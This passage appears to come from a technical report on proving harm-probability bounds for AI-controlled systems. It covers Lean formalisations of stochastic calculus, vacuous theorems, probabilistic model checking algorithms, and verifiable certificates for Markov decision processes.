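The generator $\mathcal{L}$ of a process gives the expected rate of change of a function along it. For Brownian motion, $\mathcal{L}f=\tfrac12 f''$. Dynkin's formula turns this rate into an expectation at a stopping time $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,f(X_\tau)=f(x_0)+\mathbb{E}\int_0^{\tau}\mathcal{L}f(X_s)\,ds .$$

It holds under suitable conditions, for instance when $\tau$ has an upper limit and the process stays in a bounded region until then.

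Suppose the temperature of the room is $20+0.6\,B_t$ for one unit of time and harm again begins 3 °C from the target, so harm occurs if $B$ reaches 5 or −5. Take $f(x)=x^2$, for which $\mathcal{L}f=1$, and let $\tau$ be the moment of harm or the end of the period, whichever comes first. The formula gives $\mathbb{E}\,B_\tau^2=\mathbb{E}\,\tau\le 1$. Since $B_\tau^2=25$ whenever harm has occurred, the probability of harm is at most 1/25, or 0.04. The true value is about $1.1\times10^{-6}$, twice the chance of being outside the range at the end of the period, because half of the paths that leave the range are back inside by then. The square gave the same crude bound for one discrete step, but here the bound covers every moment of the period.

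By November 2026, the square was no longer excluded. Coelho (2026), in *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4*, reports Itô's formula for every function with two continuous derivatives. The proof stops the process when it leaves a bounded region, applies the restricted formula inside, and then enlarges the region. The library therefore does contain stopping at an exit time, though as a tool for proving Itô's formula and not as a theorem about when or how often a process leaves a region. The extended formula also applies to Itô processes, which have the form

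$$X_t=x_0+\int_0^t b_s\,ds+\int_0^t\sigma_s\,dB_s ,$$

provided that $b$ and $\sigma$ have continuous paths and do not depend on future noise.

Dynkin's formula is not among the results the paper describes. The closest is a theorem in the June development that gives $\mathbb{E}\,f(B_t)$ at a fixed time $t$ for functions with bounded derivatives. The calculation for the room also requires stopping Itô's formula at the exit time and showing that the integral over the noise has expectation zero. This is a textbook argument for a bounded region and bounded $\sigma$, and today's AI provers could probably supply it.

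### Solutions, several dimensions and jumps

A harm bound for an SDE also needs a process that solves the equation. The standard proof starts from a guess, puts it into the right-hand side to obtain a better one, and repeats. Coelho shows that under the Lipschitz condition this procedure leads to exactly one solution on every time horizon. But for long horizons, the theorem determines the solution only up to a set of times and outcomes with total measure zero. A path could spend a single moment in the harm set without changing the solution in this sense, so the theorem does not settle whether harm occurs. The library provides actual sample paths only if

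$$T L_b+\sqrt{T}\,L_\sigma<1 ,$$

where $L_b$ and $L_\sigma$ limit how fast the drift and the noise strength change with the state. If both constants are 0.5, the horizon must be shorter than one unit of time. This gap looks easy to close, since the library already has continuous versions of the Itô integral.

More seriously, the library proves Itô's formula for only one continuous quantity at a time. It also proves the product rule for two quantities with the same source of noise, but its general two-dimensional formula assumes the conclusion instead of proving it. An aircraft model with position, speed and heading needs a formula for at least three quantities.

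The theory of jumps is even further from being machine-checked. The library defines a jump-diffusion by a list of properties and proves theorems about any process that has them, but it constructs such a process only for the case without jumps. One of the properties is that future changes are independent of the past. In a hybrid model, a jump usually depends on the state, as with a thermostat, so the analysis has to restart at the random moment of the jump. This requires the strong Markov property, which the library states for Markov chains but does not derive. The continuous-time theory proved in the library therefore doesn't cover even a heated room with a thermostat, which is one of the simplest stochastic hybrid systems.

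### Vacuous theorems

Coelho labels each of the library's 804 entries by how its Lean statement relates to the theorem it is named after. There are 766 full proofs, 18 restatements of theorems from other Lean libraries, and 20 "reduced cores", which prove less than their names suggest. In 11 of the reduced cores, the textbook conclusion is part of the assumptions, and the proof just extracts it. Automatic tests reject any proof that contains a gap and confirm that 1,111 definitions and theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

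One faulty theorem passed all the automatic tests. It stated that the price of an option in a model with $n$ time steps approaches the Black–Scholes price, the standard formula in continuous time, as $n$ grows. Its hypothesis was that, for every $n$, the $n$-step market offers no riskless profit. In Lean, $n$ can be 0 and division by zero gives 0, so the steps have length zero when $n=0$. The hypothesis fails in that case, so no market could satisfy it for every $n$. An earlier version of the paper had reported the result as checked from end to end, and someone found the fault only by reading the statement. The corrected theorem starts from $n=1$, and a further proof shows that ordinary markets satisfy its hypothesis.

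Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. "If A, then B" is true whenever A is impossible, so the kernel correctly accepts it. A vacuous safety claim can be absurd. Suppose that a controller lowers the temperature by 1 °C per minute when the room is at 20 °C or above and raises it by 1 °C per minute when the room is colder, with no noise. From 22 °C, the room reaches 20 °C after two minutes. The equation has no solution beyond that point, because the temperature must fall at 20 °C but rise as soon as it is any lower. No path from 22 °C therefore satisfies the equation for five minutes, which makes it a theorem that every path that does so avoids the harm set. The theorem holds even if the harm set contains 21 °C, which the room passes after one minute.

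Hypotheses could easily contradict each other by accident. Someone who can't construct a jump process will be tempted to assume one with the properties they need, and a long list of assumed properties may contain a contradiction. An AI system that drafts both the hypotheses and the proof runs the same risk, since contradictory hypotheses make every conclusion easy to prove. The remedy is to prove that some object, called a witness, satisfies the hypotheses. Coelho does this for a theorem on measures of financial risk that an external checker also tests. For a harm bound, the witness should be the deployed policy in its own world model, because any other witness would show that the hypotheses are consistent but not that they hold for that policy.

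A true theorem can also have a misleading description. The library's text once described certain results as producing a Brownian motion, when they only fixed the distributions at finite lists of times. The difference matters for a harm bound because those distributions alone do not determine whether a path ever enters the harm set.

### Formalisations written by AI

Formalizations of Brownian motion, Itô's formula and solutions of SDEs all appeared in Lean within about a year, and AI systems did part of the work. Coelho used Claude Code throughout to write the finance library, which has grown from about 52,000 to 158,000 lines since an earlier version of its paper. At this pace, the missing results on exit times and the multidimensional case may be formalized soon.

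Corenflos (2026), in *An iterated-logarithm price of anytime validity for log-optimal e-processes*, went further and had Claude write a whole formalisation. An e-process is a nonnegative running measure of evidence against a statistical hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time, so it reaches 20 with probability at most 5%, however long the researcher collects data. Harm bounds from barrier functions use the same argument, with the harm set in place of the value 20. Corenflos shows that, for a particular problem with normally distributed data, no single e-process can stay within a fixed distance of the best possible evidence at every sample size, though the gap grows extremely slowly, like $\log\log T$ for $T$ observations.

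Claude worked from Corenflos's proofs, and Lean accepted every lemma, proposition and theorem. The work also extended one of the paper's results from finite sample spaces to all sample spaces. While stating another claim in Lean, Corenflos noticed that the proposition cited as its proof established only half of the claim.

The formalisation takes five published results as hypotheses: a theorem on optimal stopping, the law of the iterated logarithm, and three results from the literature on e-processes. Lean has checked that the paper's theorems follow from these five, but not the five themselves. *Iterated Graph Systems (I)* (2026), on random walks and their limits, also takes quoted results as hypotheses, and its Lean proofs are by Harmonic's system Aristotle. This practice is common in areas that Lean's library covers poorly. According to Coelho, the benchmark StochBench contains 450 graduate-level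 problems on random processes and states 336 of them with required properties as hypotheses, because tools such as the Itô integral are missing. Assuming a textbook theorem is a small risk if the Lean version matches the textbook, but a mistake in transcribing it could make the hypothesis false, and anything might then be provable from it.

People still have to look for such slips. For *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026), a mathematician directed an AI system for about a month while it wrote the Lean proof of a result on large numbers of interacting particles. The mathematician still had to judge the statement. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) divides the work in the same way for system identification, which means estimating a model from measured data, and adds that control engineers have not yet widely adopted proof assistants.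 The people most likely to notice a wrong assumption about an aircraft or a power grid may therefore be unable to read the formal statement that contains it.

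## Computing harm probabilities in finite models

Analyzing a world model with finitely many states requires little of the probability theory that Lean's library still lacks. The harm probabilities satisfy a system of equations with one unknown per state. Programs called probabilistic model checkers build and solve this system automatically, and PRISM, Storm and mcsta are mature examples. However, a common solution method can return a probability that is far too low, and realistic models can have too many states to store.

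### From a model description to an answer

One example is a machine with four states: Running, Stopped, Fault and Harm. From Running, it moves to Stopped with probability 0.9 and to Fault with probability 0.1. In Fault, the policy chooses between two actions. "Repair" leads to Running with probability 0.8, to Stopped with 0.15 and to Harm with 0.05. "Shut down" leads to Stopped with probability 0.98 and to Harm with 0.02. The machine never leaves Stopped or Harm.

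Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, describe the workflow of such a program. For this machine it has six steps:

1. The user describes the model in a modelling language, as a set of variables and rules for how they change.
2. The program applies the rules to the starting state, then to each new state it finds, until no new ones appear. This produces the state graph.
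3. The user writes a query. In PRISM's notation, `Pmax=? [F "Harm"]` asks for the largest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching Harm.
4. A graph search finds the states whose probability is 0 or 1. Here Stopped gets 0 and Harm gets 1. The search only looks at which moves are possible, so it is usually much faster than the numerical work.
5. The program solves the equations for the remaining states, Running and Fault.
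6. It compares the result with the limit $\varepsilon$.

Write $x_R$ and $x_F$ for the largest harm probabilities from Running and Fault. The equations are

$$x_R = 0.1\,x_F, \qquad x_F = \max\{\,0.8\,x_R + 0.05,\; 0.02\,\}.$$

If repair is the more dangerous action, then $x_F = 0.08\,x_F + 0.05$, so $x_F = 0.05/0.92 \approx 0.0543$ and $x_R \approx 0.00543$. Since 0.0543 is larger than 0.02, the assumption holds. The safest policy always shuts down, and its harm probability from Running is $0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.002$.

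With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ every policy passes, so a developer could install any neural network in this machine without analysing it. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ no policy passes. With $\varepsilon = 0.003$ whether a policy passes depends on the network, so the program has to evaluate the network in every reachable state to obtain a Markov chain, and compute the harm probability of that chain. If the network stores information about past observations, the state must include that memory, which can make the model far larger.

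The maximum also bounds the harm probability of policies that use memory or randomness. Some policy with one fixed action per state always reaches this maximum, as Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues explain in *The Revised Practitioner’s Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (2026). A policy that observes only part of the state cannot exceed the maximum either. This bound is useful because verification is undecidable for policies with partial observations, as Volk and colleagues note.

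Users can also check properties other than reachability, such as whether an alarm always sounds before harm occurs. The program then adds an automaton to the model to track what has happened so far. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), the computation required grows polynomially with the size of the MDP but can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula that expresses the property.

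### The Bellman operator

The equations for the machine are an instance of a general rule. Let $x$ assign a number between 0 and 1 to each state, and let $P(s,a,s')$ be the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The Bellman operator $\mathcal{B}$ turns $x$ into a new assignment:

$$(\mathcal{B}x)(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in H,\\[2pt] \displaystyle\max_{a}\sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,x(s') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

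For the safest policy, a minimum replaces the maximum. The harm probabilities satisfy $\mathcal{B}x = x$, so they are a fixed point of $\mathcal{B}$, though there can be others. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, point out that assigning 1 to every state always gives a fixed point, since the average of ones is one. The harm probabilities are the least fixed point.

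To see why, let $x^{(0)}$ be 1 on the harm set and 0 elsewhere, and let $x^{(k)}$ be the result of applying $\mathcal{B}$ to it $k$ times. Then $x^{(k)}(s)$ is the largest probability of reaching harm from $s$ within $k$ steps. As $k$ grows, these values converge from below to the largest probability of ever reaching harm from $s$. Any other fixed point $u$ is 1 on the harm set and at least 0 elsewhere, so $x^{(0)} \le u$ in every state. The operator preserves this order, because larger values for the next states give a larger average. So $x^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{B}x^{(k)} \le \mathcal{B}u = u$ whenever $x^{(k)} \le u$. By induction, $x^{(k)} \le u$ for every $k$, so the limit is also at most $u$.

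This argument still works if $u$ only satisfies $\mathcal{B}u \le u$. Any such $u$ therefore gives an upper bound on the probability of harm from every state, regardless of how it was found. Certificates for finite models rely on this fact.

### Value iteration can stop too early

Value iteration computes $x^{(1)}, x^{(2)}, \dots$ until successive values barely change. For Running, it gives 0.005 after two rounds, 0.0054 after four and 0.005432 after six, against a true value of about 0.0054348. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* describes value iteration as the most common method in these tools because it is fast and scales well.

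For years, tools stopped when no value changed by more than a small tolerance. This rule can fail badly. Suppose that a state moves to harm with probability $10^{-7}$, moves to safety with probability $10^{-7}$, and otherwise stays where it is. Harm and safety are equally likely, so the true harm probability is 0.5. Value iteration computes

$$x^{(k+1)} = (1 - 2\times10^{-7})\,x^{(k)} + 10^{-7}.$$

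The first round raises the value from 0 to $10^{-7}$. With a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, the tool stops there and reports $10^{-7}$, which is five million times too low. Coming within $10^{-6}$ of the true value would take about 66 million rounds. With a relative tolerance, which compares the change with the current value, the tool still stops too early, after about 900,000 rounds, and reports 0.083.

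The example could describe a real machine that acts ten times a second and runs for about six days on average before it fails or retires. Value iteration approaches the harm probability from below, so stopping early always makes the system look safer than it is.

### Interval iteration and end components

Interval iteration adds an upper sequence that starts at 1 in every state that the graph search has not settled. After eight rounds, the two sequences bound the machine's harm probability from Running between 0.005434 and 0.005476. The tool stops when the two values are close enough. Apart from rounding errors, the upper value is a valid harm bound at every round. In the slow example, the gap after one round is 0.9999998, so the tool cannot stop too early, but it needs about 69 million rounds to reduce the gap to $10^{-6}$.

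The upper sequence can also get stuck. Suppose that Running has an extra action, "wait", after which the machine is still Running. The equation becomes

$$x_R = \max\{\,x_R,\; 0.1\,x_F\,\}.$$

If $x_R$ starts at 1, it stays at 1 forever. Waiting never causes harm, so the largest harm probability is still 0.00543, but the upper sequence does not converge to that value.

Running and the action "wait" form an end component. An end component is a set of states and actions within which a policy can remain forever and get from any state to any other. Stopped is an end component too, but the graph search already sets its value to 0. The search cannot do this for Running because harm is reachable from there. A policy can move around inside an end component without making progress, so the equations allow values that are too high.

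The usual fix merges each end component into one state and keeps only the actions that can leave it, which here removes "wait". After merging, every policy ends up in harm or in a state from which harm is unreachable, and the equations have only one solution. For the smallest harm probability, the graph search is enough. With "wait" available, a policy that starts in Running can avoid harm forever, so the search sets the minimum there to 0.

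### Faster ways to an upper bound

*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) proposes also computing the probability that the outcome is still open after $k$ steps. In the slow example, after one step, the probability of harm is $a = 10^{-7}$ and the probability that nothing has happened is $b = 1 - 2\times10^{-7}$. If nothing has happened, the system is back where it started, so the true value $v$ satisfies

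$$v = a + b\,v, \qquad v = \frac{a}{1-b} = 0.5 .$$

The method needs one round here instead of 69 million. In a Markov chain with many undecided states, the system may be in any of them after $k$ steps. The method computes $a/(1-b)$ for each state and uses the smallest and largest results as bounds on the probability of eventual harm from any undecided state. The original version does not work for MDPs with end components, but *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Azeem, Kretinsky and Weininger, 2025) extends it to them.

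*Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) introduces a method that guesses an upper bound and then tries to prove it. After seven rounds, ordinary value iteration gives 0.005432 for Running and 0.0543456 for Fault. Adding 0.0001 to each produces the guess $u$, with values 0.005532 and 0.0544456. Applying the Bellman operator $\mathcal{B}$ once gives 0.0054446 and 0.0544256. Both values are lower than before, so $\mathcal{B}u \le u$, which proves that $u$ is an upper bound. In the slow example, the method would start from $10^{-7}$ and might guess $1.1\times10^{-6}$. The operator raises this to about $1.2\times10^{-6}$, so the tool rejects the guess and continues iterating.

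### Policy iteration and linear programming

Policy iteration starts with any policy, computes its harm probabilities, and switches to a different action wherever this makes harm more likely. If the first policy chooses "shut down" in Fault, the harm probabilities are 0.002 from Running and 0.02 from Fault. Repair would give $0.8 \times 0.002 + 0.05 = 0.0516$ in Fault, so the method switches to repair and solves the equations again. The new values are $1/184$ for Running and $5/92$ for Fault. No further switch increases them, so they are the exact maximum. There are finitely many policies with one fixed action per state, so the method always finishes.

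Linear programming turns each action into an inequality. It minimizes $x_R + x_F$ subject to $x_R \ge 0.1\,x_F$, $x_F \ge 0.8\,x_R + 0.05$ and $x_F \ge 0.02$. The solution is again $x_R = 1/184$ and $x_F = 5/92$. Hartmanns and colleagues describe this as the only known approach that runs in polynomial time, whereas value iteration and policy iteration take exponential time in the worst case.

Both methods are exact in theory, but most programs use floating-point numbers, which carry only about 16 digits. Hartmanns and colleagues built a family of models that shows the resulting errors. Two chains of $n$ states start from the same state. In each chain, one action moves a step forward with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns to the start, and another jumps to a good or bad end with equal probability. The correct smallest and largest probabilities of reaching the good end are 1/3 and 2/3.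 For $n = 20$, ordinary value iteration gives 0.247 and 0.5. The linear programming solvers are correct only up to some $n$ between 18 and 34, depending on the solver, and Storm's floating-point policy iteration only up to 20. A smaller tolerance only delays the failure to a larger $n$.

Policy iteration can also fail if the program evaluates each policy only to within $\delta$. Hartmanns and colleagues prove that the final answer can then be wrong by more than $\delta$, because a small error can hide a better action.

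Storm's exact mode uses fractions and gives the right answers for this family, but it takes longer, partly because the numerators and denominators can grow very large. A compromise is to round the result of every operation up when computing an upper bound. Chatterjee and colleagues note that this keeps the bound valid but can slow the method down or stop it from converging.

### Time limits and continuous time

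Because the target statement has a horizon $T$, value iteration needs no stopping rule. After $T$ rounds, it gives the largest probability of harm within $T$ steps. With a horizon, the most dangerous action may depend on the time left. Suppose one action causes harm immediately with probability 0.1, and another always causes harm but only after three steps. The first is more dangerous with two steps left, but the second is more dangerous with ten.

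A long horizon can still take a lot of computation. A system that acts ten times a second takes about 315 million steps in a year, and each step requires a pass over the whole model. The probability of harm with no time limit is an upper bound on the probability within the horizon and often takes fewer passes to compute, but it is useless when harm is certain to happen eventually, because the bound is then 1.

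For a continuous-time Markov chain, the standard method is uniformization. Choose a rate $q$ at least as large as the rate at which the system leaves any state. Imagine a clock that ticks at random moments, $q$ times per unit of time on average. At each tick the system takes one step of an ordinary Markov chain, and states that it leaves more slowly than $q$ get some probability of staying put. The number of ticks by time $t$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean $qt$, so

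$$\Pr(\text{harm by } t) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} e^{-qt}\,\frac{(qt)^k}{k!}\;x^{(k)}(s_0),$$

where $x^{(k)}(s_0)$ is the probability of harm within $k$ steps from the starting state $s_0$.

For example, suppose that each of two servers breaks down once every thousand hours and takes two hours to repair, on average, and that harm means both are down at once. The fastest rate is 0.501 per hour, which occurs when one server is down and either its repair ends (0.5) or the other server fails (0.001). With $q = 0.501$, a year has about 4,389 ticks on average, and the probability of harm within the year is about 3.4%. The probability of more than 4,900 ticks is below one in a billion, so a tool can stop the sum there and add one billionth to get an upper bound.

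### Uncertain probabilities

The probabilities in a model are often estimates. An interval MDP replaces each one with a range, and the Bellman operator then uses the worst values in those ranges. Volk and colleagues demonstrate this with First Orchard, a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. With a fair die, the best policy loses with probability 0.37. If each face may have any probability between 5/36 and 7/36, the best policy can only guarantee that the probability of losing is at most 0.57. In this game, that small change in the die affects the probability of losing far more than the players' strategy does.

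### Speed and reliability of the tools

Hartmanns and colleagues compared the methods in Storm and mcsta on 80 benchmark problems, with 16 GB of memory and 15 minutes per problem. They chose problems that at least one method solved within two minutes and that took at least one method more than five seconds. They did not include PRISM in the comparison.

| Method | Tool | Correct | Wrong | No result |
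|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value iteration | Storm | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Ordinary value iteration | mcsta | 72 | 7 | 1 |
| Interval iteration | Storm | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Optimistic value iteration | Storm | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Policy iteration with fractions | Storm | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Linear programming (Gurobi) | Storm | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| Linear programming with fractions (SoPlex) | Storm | 10 | 0 | 70 |

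Ordinary value iteration was the fastest method, but Storm's version gave a wrong answer on one problem in sixteen. In Storm, the methods with an upper bound solved more problems and made no known errors, so there is little reason to compute a harm bound with the ordinary version. Linear programming's polynomial-time guarantee helped little in practice, even with commercial solvers.

How the algorithms rank depends on the models. Hartmanns and colleagues also tested them on 200 problems from a tool that monitors a system while it runs. These models contain many transitions back to the starting state. Value iteration did clearly worse on them than policy iteration and linear programming, and it often gave wrong results.

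A method that is correct in theory can also be implemented incorrectly. In mcsta, interval iteration gave 12 wrong answers, sound value iteration 13 and optimistic value iteration 2. The researchers suspect that these came at least partly from errors in the code that merges end components. They could detect wrong answers only on the 71 problems with a known solution, and they counted an answer as wrong if it was off by more than one part in a thousand. They generally accepted any answer below $10^{-8}$ when the true value was also below $10^{-8}$. Limits on catastrophic harm may well lie in that range, so the comparison is weak evidence of how accurate the tools are there.

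### State explosion

Each variable in a model multiplies the number of states by the number of values it can take. First Orchard has four trees with up to four fruits each, six distances for the raven (from five steps away to none), and seven states of the die (not yet thrown, or one of six results). This makes 26,250 combinations, of which 22,469 can occur in the game. Forty components that can each be working or failed give about a trillion states, and a hundred give about $10^{30}$. This growth is called state explosion.

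Memory usually runs out first. If each transition takes 16 bytes, half for its probability and half for the number of the next state, 16 GB holds about a billion transitions. Several techniques can stretch this limit:

- Decision diagrams store repeated parts of the model only once. Storm represents the 44,954 transitions of First Orchard with 946 nodes. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol whose models had more than $10^{10}$ states. A plain list with one 8-byte number per state would have needed 80 GB. The technique works best on models with a regular structure.
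- Bisimulation minimisation merges states that behave identically. In First Orchard, swapping the apples and cherries changes nothing, and merging such states reduces their number by 95%. But in the comparison by Hartmanns and colleagues, finding the states to merge took longer than it saved on almost every problem.
- Partial exploration builds only the part of the model in which the system almost certainly remains. If the system leaves this part with probability at most $\delta$, adding $\delta$ to the computed result gives a valid harm bound. Depending on the model, this can be faster or slower than building everything.
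- Compositional methods solve the parts of a model separately and combine the results. *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (2024) adapts optimistic value iteration to this setting.

A neural network policy probably makes some of these techniques less effective, because its choices need not follow the regular structure of the model. Volk and colleagues had a mild version of this problem with First Orchard, where the decision tree for Storm's best policy had 15 layers by default. They found a small tree only after supplying suitable questions by hand, such as whether one kind of fruit is the most plentiful, and searching for a policy that fits such a tree. Bounding the probability of harm under the worst policy avoids the problem because it leaves the network out of the model, but the bound may be too high to be useful.

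## Certificates for finite models and what it costs to check them

Users cannot tell whether a probabilistic model checker's result is correct from the number alone. Chatterjee and colleagues list four sources of error. The program may contain a bug. Its algorithm may be unsound, such as value iteration that stops once the values barely change. Floating-point arithmetic adds rounding errors. External software that the program relies on, such as a commercial linear programming solver, may also have faults.

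One remedy is to prove the model checker correct. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) did this in Isabelle in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*. Their proof extends from the definition of an MDP to floating-point code in LLVM, a low-level language that compilers turn into machine code. They report that the program is competitive with the leading tools. But the proof covers only one algorithm in one program, and anyone who wants to confirm a result has to repeat the whole computation.

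The other remedy is a certifying algorithm, which returns a certificate along with its answer. A fault in the model checker may then prevent it from producing a valid certificate, but cannot cause a false bound to be accepted. Competitions for software verifiers and logic solvers already use formally verified certificate checkers.

### One inequality for each action

A certificate for an upper bound assigns a number $x(s)$ between 0 and 1 to each state. The number is 1 on the harm set, and everywhere else

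$$\sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,x(s') \;\le\; x(s) \qquad \text{for every action } a .$$

In other words, the Bellman operator for the most dangerous policy does not increase $x$ in any state. Because the harm probabilities are the operator's least fixed point, the probability of harm from $s$ is then at most $x(s)$ under any policy. This reasoning is called fixed point induction, and the Knaster–Tarski theorem is its general form.

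For the machine with the states Running, Fault, Stopped and Harm, suppose someone claims limits of 0.006 from Running and 0.055 from Fault, with 0 for Stopped. Someone else claims 0.0055 and 0.054. The checker has three inequalities to test:

| State and action | Limits 0.006 and 0.055 | Limits 0.0055 and 0.054 |
|---|---|---|
| Running | 0.1 × 0.055 = 0.0055 ≤ 0.006 | 0.1 × 0.054 = 0.0054 ≤ 0.0055 |
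| Fault, repair | 0.8 × 0.006 + 0.05 = 0.0548 ≤ 0.055 | 0.8 × 0.0055 + 0.05 = 0.0544 > 0.054 |
| Fault, shut down | 0.02 ≤ 0.055 | 0.02 ≤ 0.054 |

It accepts the first certificate and rejects the second because of the repair action. The rejection is correct because the true maximum from Fault is about 0.0543.

A checker can also reject true bounds, because the numbers must be consistent with one another as well as large enough. The limits 0.0055 and 0.0545 form a valid certificate. If we raise the first to 0.006, both numbers are still correct upper bounds, but repair now gives 0.0548, which is more than 0.0545, so the checker rejects them.

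Checking a certificate takes one multiplication per transition, however long the certificate took to find. In the example where harm and safety each have a probability of $10^{-7}$ per step, interval iteration needed about 69 million rounds to get close to the harm probability of 0.5. To check that 0.5 is an upper bound, we only need to calculate $(1-2\times10^{-7})\times 0.5+10^{-7}=0.5$.

The checker also does not have to identify end components. A model checker that merges an end component into one state gives all the original states in it the same value. An action that stays inside the component then averages equal numbers, so its inequality holds automatically. For example, if Running has the extra action "wait", the inequality for waiting is $x_R \le x_R$. Users therefore no longer have to trust the merging code, which Hartmanns and colleagues suspected of causing some of mcsta's wrong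 answers.

The first certificate in the table covers every policy. To certify a single policy, the checker tests only the action that policy chooses in each state. If a neural network always shuts the machine down in Fault, the limits 0.002 and 0.02 pass, which proves the claim with $\varepsilon = 0.003$. They would fail if the network chose repair, which gives 0.0516. The proof therefore also requires confirming which action the network chooses in Fault.

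These certificates have no time horizon, so they are useless where harm is certain to happen eventually. A modeller can prove a bound for a horizon of $T$ steps by adding the number of remaining steps to the state, but this can multiply the size of the model and the certificate by $T$.

### Lower bounds

Reversing the inequality does not give a valid test for lower bounds. If we assign 1 to every state, the Bellman operator leaves all the values unchanged, so the test would wrongly show that harm is certain in every model. The Knaster–Tarski theorem implies only that values satisfying the reversed inequality lie below the greatest fixed point, whereas the harm probabilities are the least fixed point. In the machine, the state Stopped causes the problem because it leads only to itself, so its inequality is $x \le x$, which any number satisfies.

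Chatterjee and colleagues solve this by adding a ranking function, which gives each state a whole number or infinity. States in the harm set have rank 0. For a lower bound that holds under every policy, the rank of any other state must, for each action, be at least one more than the smallest rank among the possible next states. A state with a finite rank can therefore reach harm under any policy, and the certificate may assign a positive probability only to such states. Stopped would need a rank greater than its own, so its rank is infinite and the certificate must assign it 0. With rank 1 for Fault and rank 2 for Running, the values 0.02 for Fault and 0.002 for Running pass the check, which proves that no policy for this machine can meet a limit of $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

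A lower bound for the most dangerous policy needs more care. Suppose again that Running has the action "wait", and someone claims that this policy causes harm with probability 0.5 from Running and 0.45 from Fault. Waiting gives an expected value of 0.5, and repair gives $0.8\times0.5+0.05=0.45$, so the reversed inequalities hold although both claims are far too high. A ranking function that may use any action does not reveal the error, because harm is reachable from Running.

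The solution is to certify a particular policy, called a witness strategy, and compute the ranks using only its actions. The policy behind the false claim waits forever, so it never reaches harm and the rank of Running is infinite. The certificate does not need to store the policy if the ranking function uses only actions whose expected next value is at least $x(s)$. With a claim of 0.5 for Running, waiting is the only such action.

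Proving that harm is rare requires only an upper bound on its largest probability, which is easier to certify than a lower bound. Hölzl's 2017 work in Isabelle already included a verified theory of certificates for such upper bounds. Lower bounds are useful for showing that a limit cannot be met, and for specifications that compare a policy with doing nothing.

Chatterjee and colleagues also give certificates for expected costs, such as the average repair bill before the machine stops. Infinity causes a similar problem here, because it equals any finite cost plus half of infinity and so can pass as a lower bound even when the true average is small. They therefore allow an infinite lower bound only where a further ranking function proves that the system may never reach its target.

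### Farkas certificates and witnessing subsystems

In 2020, Funke, Jantsch and Baier proposed a different kind of certificate, the Farkas certificate, which is a solution to a system of linear inequalities. It is named after a lemma about when such systems have solutions. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) explains that when a certificate proves that some policy reaches a set of states with at least a given probability, its numbers are how often, on average, that policy takes each action in each state.

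For the machine, such a certificate might list 1.08 visits to Running and 0.108 repairs. The checker confirms that the machine enters each state at least as often as it leaves it. The machine enters Running once at the start and again after 80% of repairs, for a total of $1+0.8\times0.108=1.0864$ times, which is enough for 1.08 visits. It enters Fault after a tenth of the visits to Running, which is exactly 0.108 times. Each repair causes harm with probability 0.05, so the worst policy causes harm with probability at least $0.05\times0.108=0.0054$. This proof does not need a ranking function.

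A Farkas certificate bounds the probability only from the initial state, whereas a fixed point certificate bounds it from every state. The target statement has a set of permitted starting states, so a fixed point certificate suits it better. Chatterjee and colleagues add that the 2020 version of Farkas certificates applies only to models without end components and has no formally verified checker. Baier and colleagues have since modified Farkas certificates to bound the probabilities from every state as well.

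A Farkas certificate also identifies a witnessing subsystem, a part of the model that is enough to prove the claim without counting any path that leaves it. For example, if we keep only Running and Stopped, the machine reaches Stopped with probability 0.9, so the probability of harm is at most 0.1. Adding Fault lowers this bound to about 0.0054. If a policy violates its limit, an engineer can see where the danger comes from by examining a small subsystem that exceeds the limit on its own.

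Witnessing subsystems are easier to read than a list of a million numbers, but they take more work to check because the checker has to solve the subsystem instead of testing each inequality once. Finding the smallest one can also be slow. Baier and colleagues searched for smallest subsystems in a computer network protocol model with only 128 states. Their faster method solved nine of twelve problems, each in between a quarter of a second and about six minutes, and exceeded the ten-minute limit on the other three.

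### Certificates from Storm

Chatterjee and colleagues extended Storm to produce fixed point certificates and tested it on the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a standard collection of models. They used all 366 problems that concern reachability or expected cost in an MDP and whose model Storm can build within five minutes. Because this collection contains no models with non-trivial end components, they added 71 problems from other sources. Each run had four processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 15 minutes. Storm had to certify an upper and a lower bound for every state, with a relative difference of at most one in a million.

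They compared policy iteration in exact fractions with seven variants of interval iteration in floating-point arithmetic. Exact policy iteration and the best variant of interval iteration together certified 396 of 447 problems, or 89%. (The two groups of problems total 437, a discrepancy in the paper's figures.) Neither method was clearly better, because each solved many problems that the other could not.

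Every certificate from exact policy iteration was valid, but many from ordinary interval iteration were not. Rounding alone can make a certificate invalid. In the machine example, the exact maximum probabilities are $1/184$ from Running and $5/92$ from Fault. Rounded to the nearest seventh decimal place, they are 0.0054348 and 0.0543478. Repair then gives $0.8\times0.0054348+0.05=0.05434784$, which is more than Fault's rounded value of 0.0543478, so an exact checker rejects the certificate. If we round both probabilities up, the second becomes 0.0543479 and the certificate passes.

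Chatterjee and colleagues tried two remedies. Safe rounding rounds every operation up when computing an upper bound and down when computing a lower one. Smoothing replaces the Bellman operator by a mixture of the old values and the new ones,

$$\mathcal{B}_\gamma x \;=\; \gamma\,x + (1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{B}x , \qquad 0\le\gamma<1 .$$

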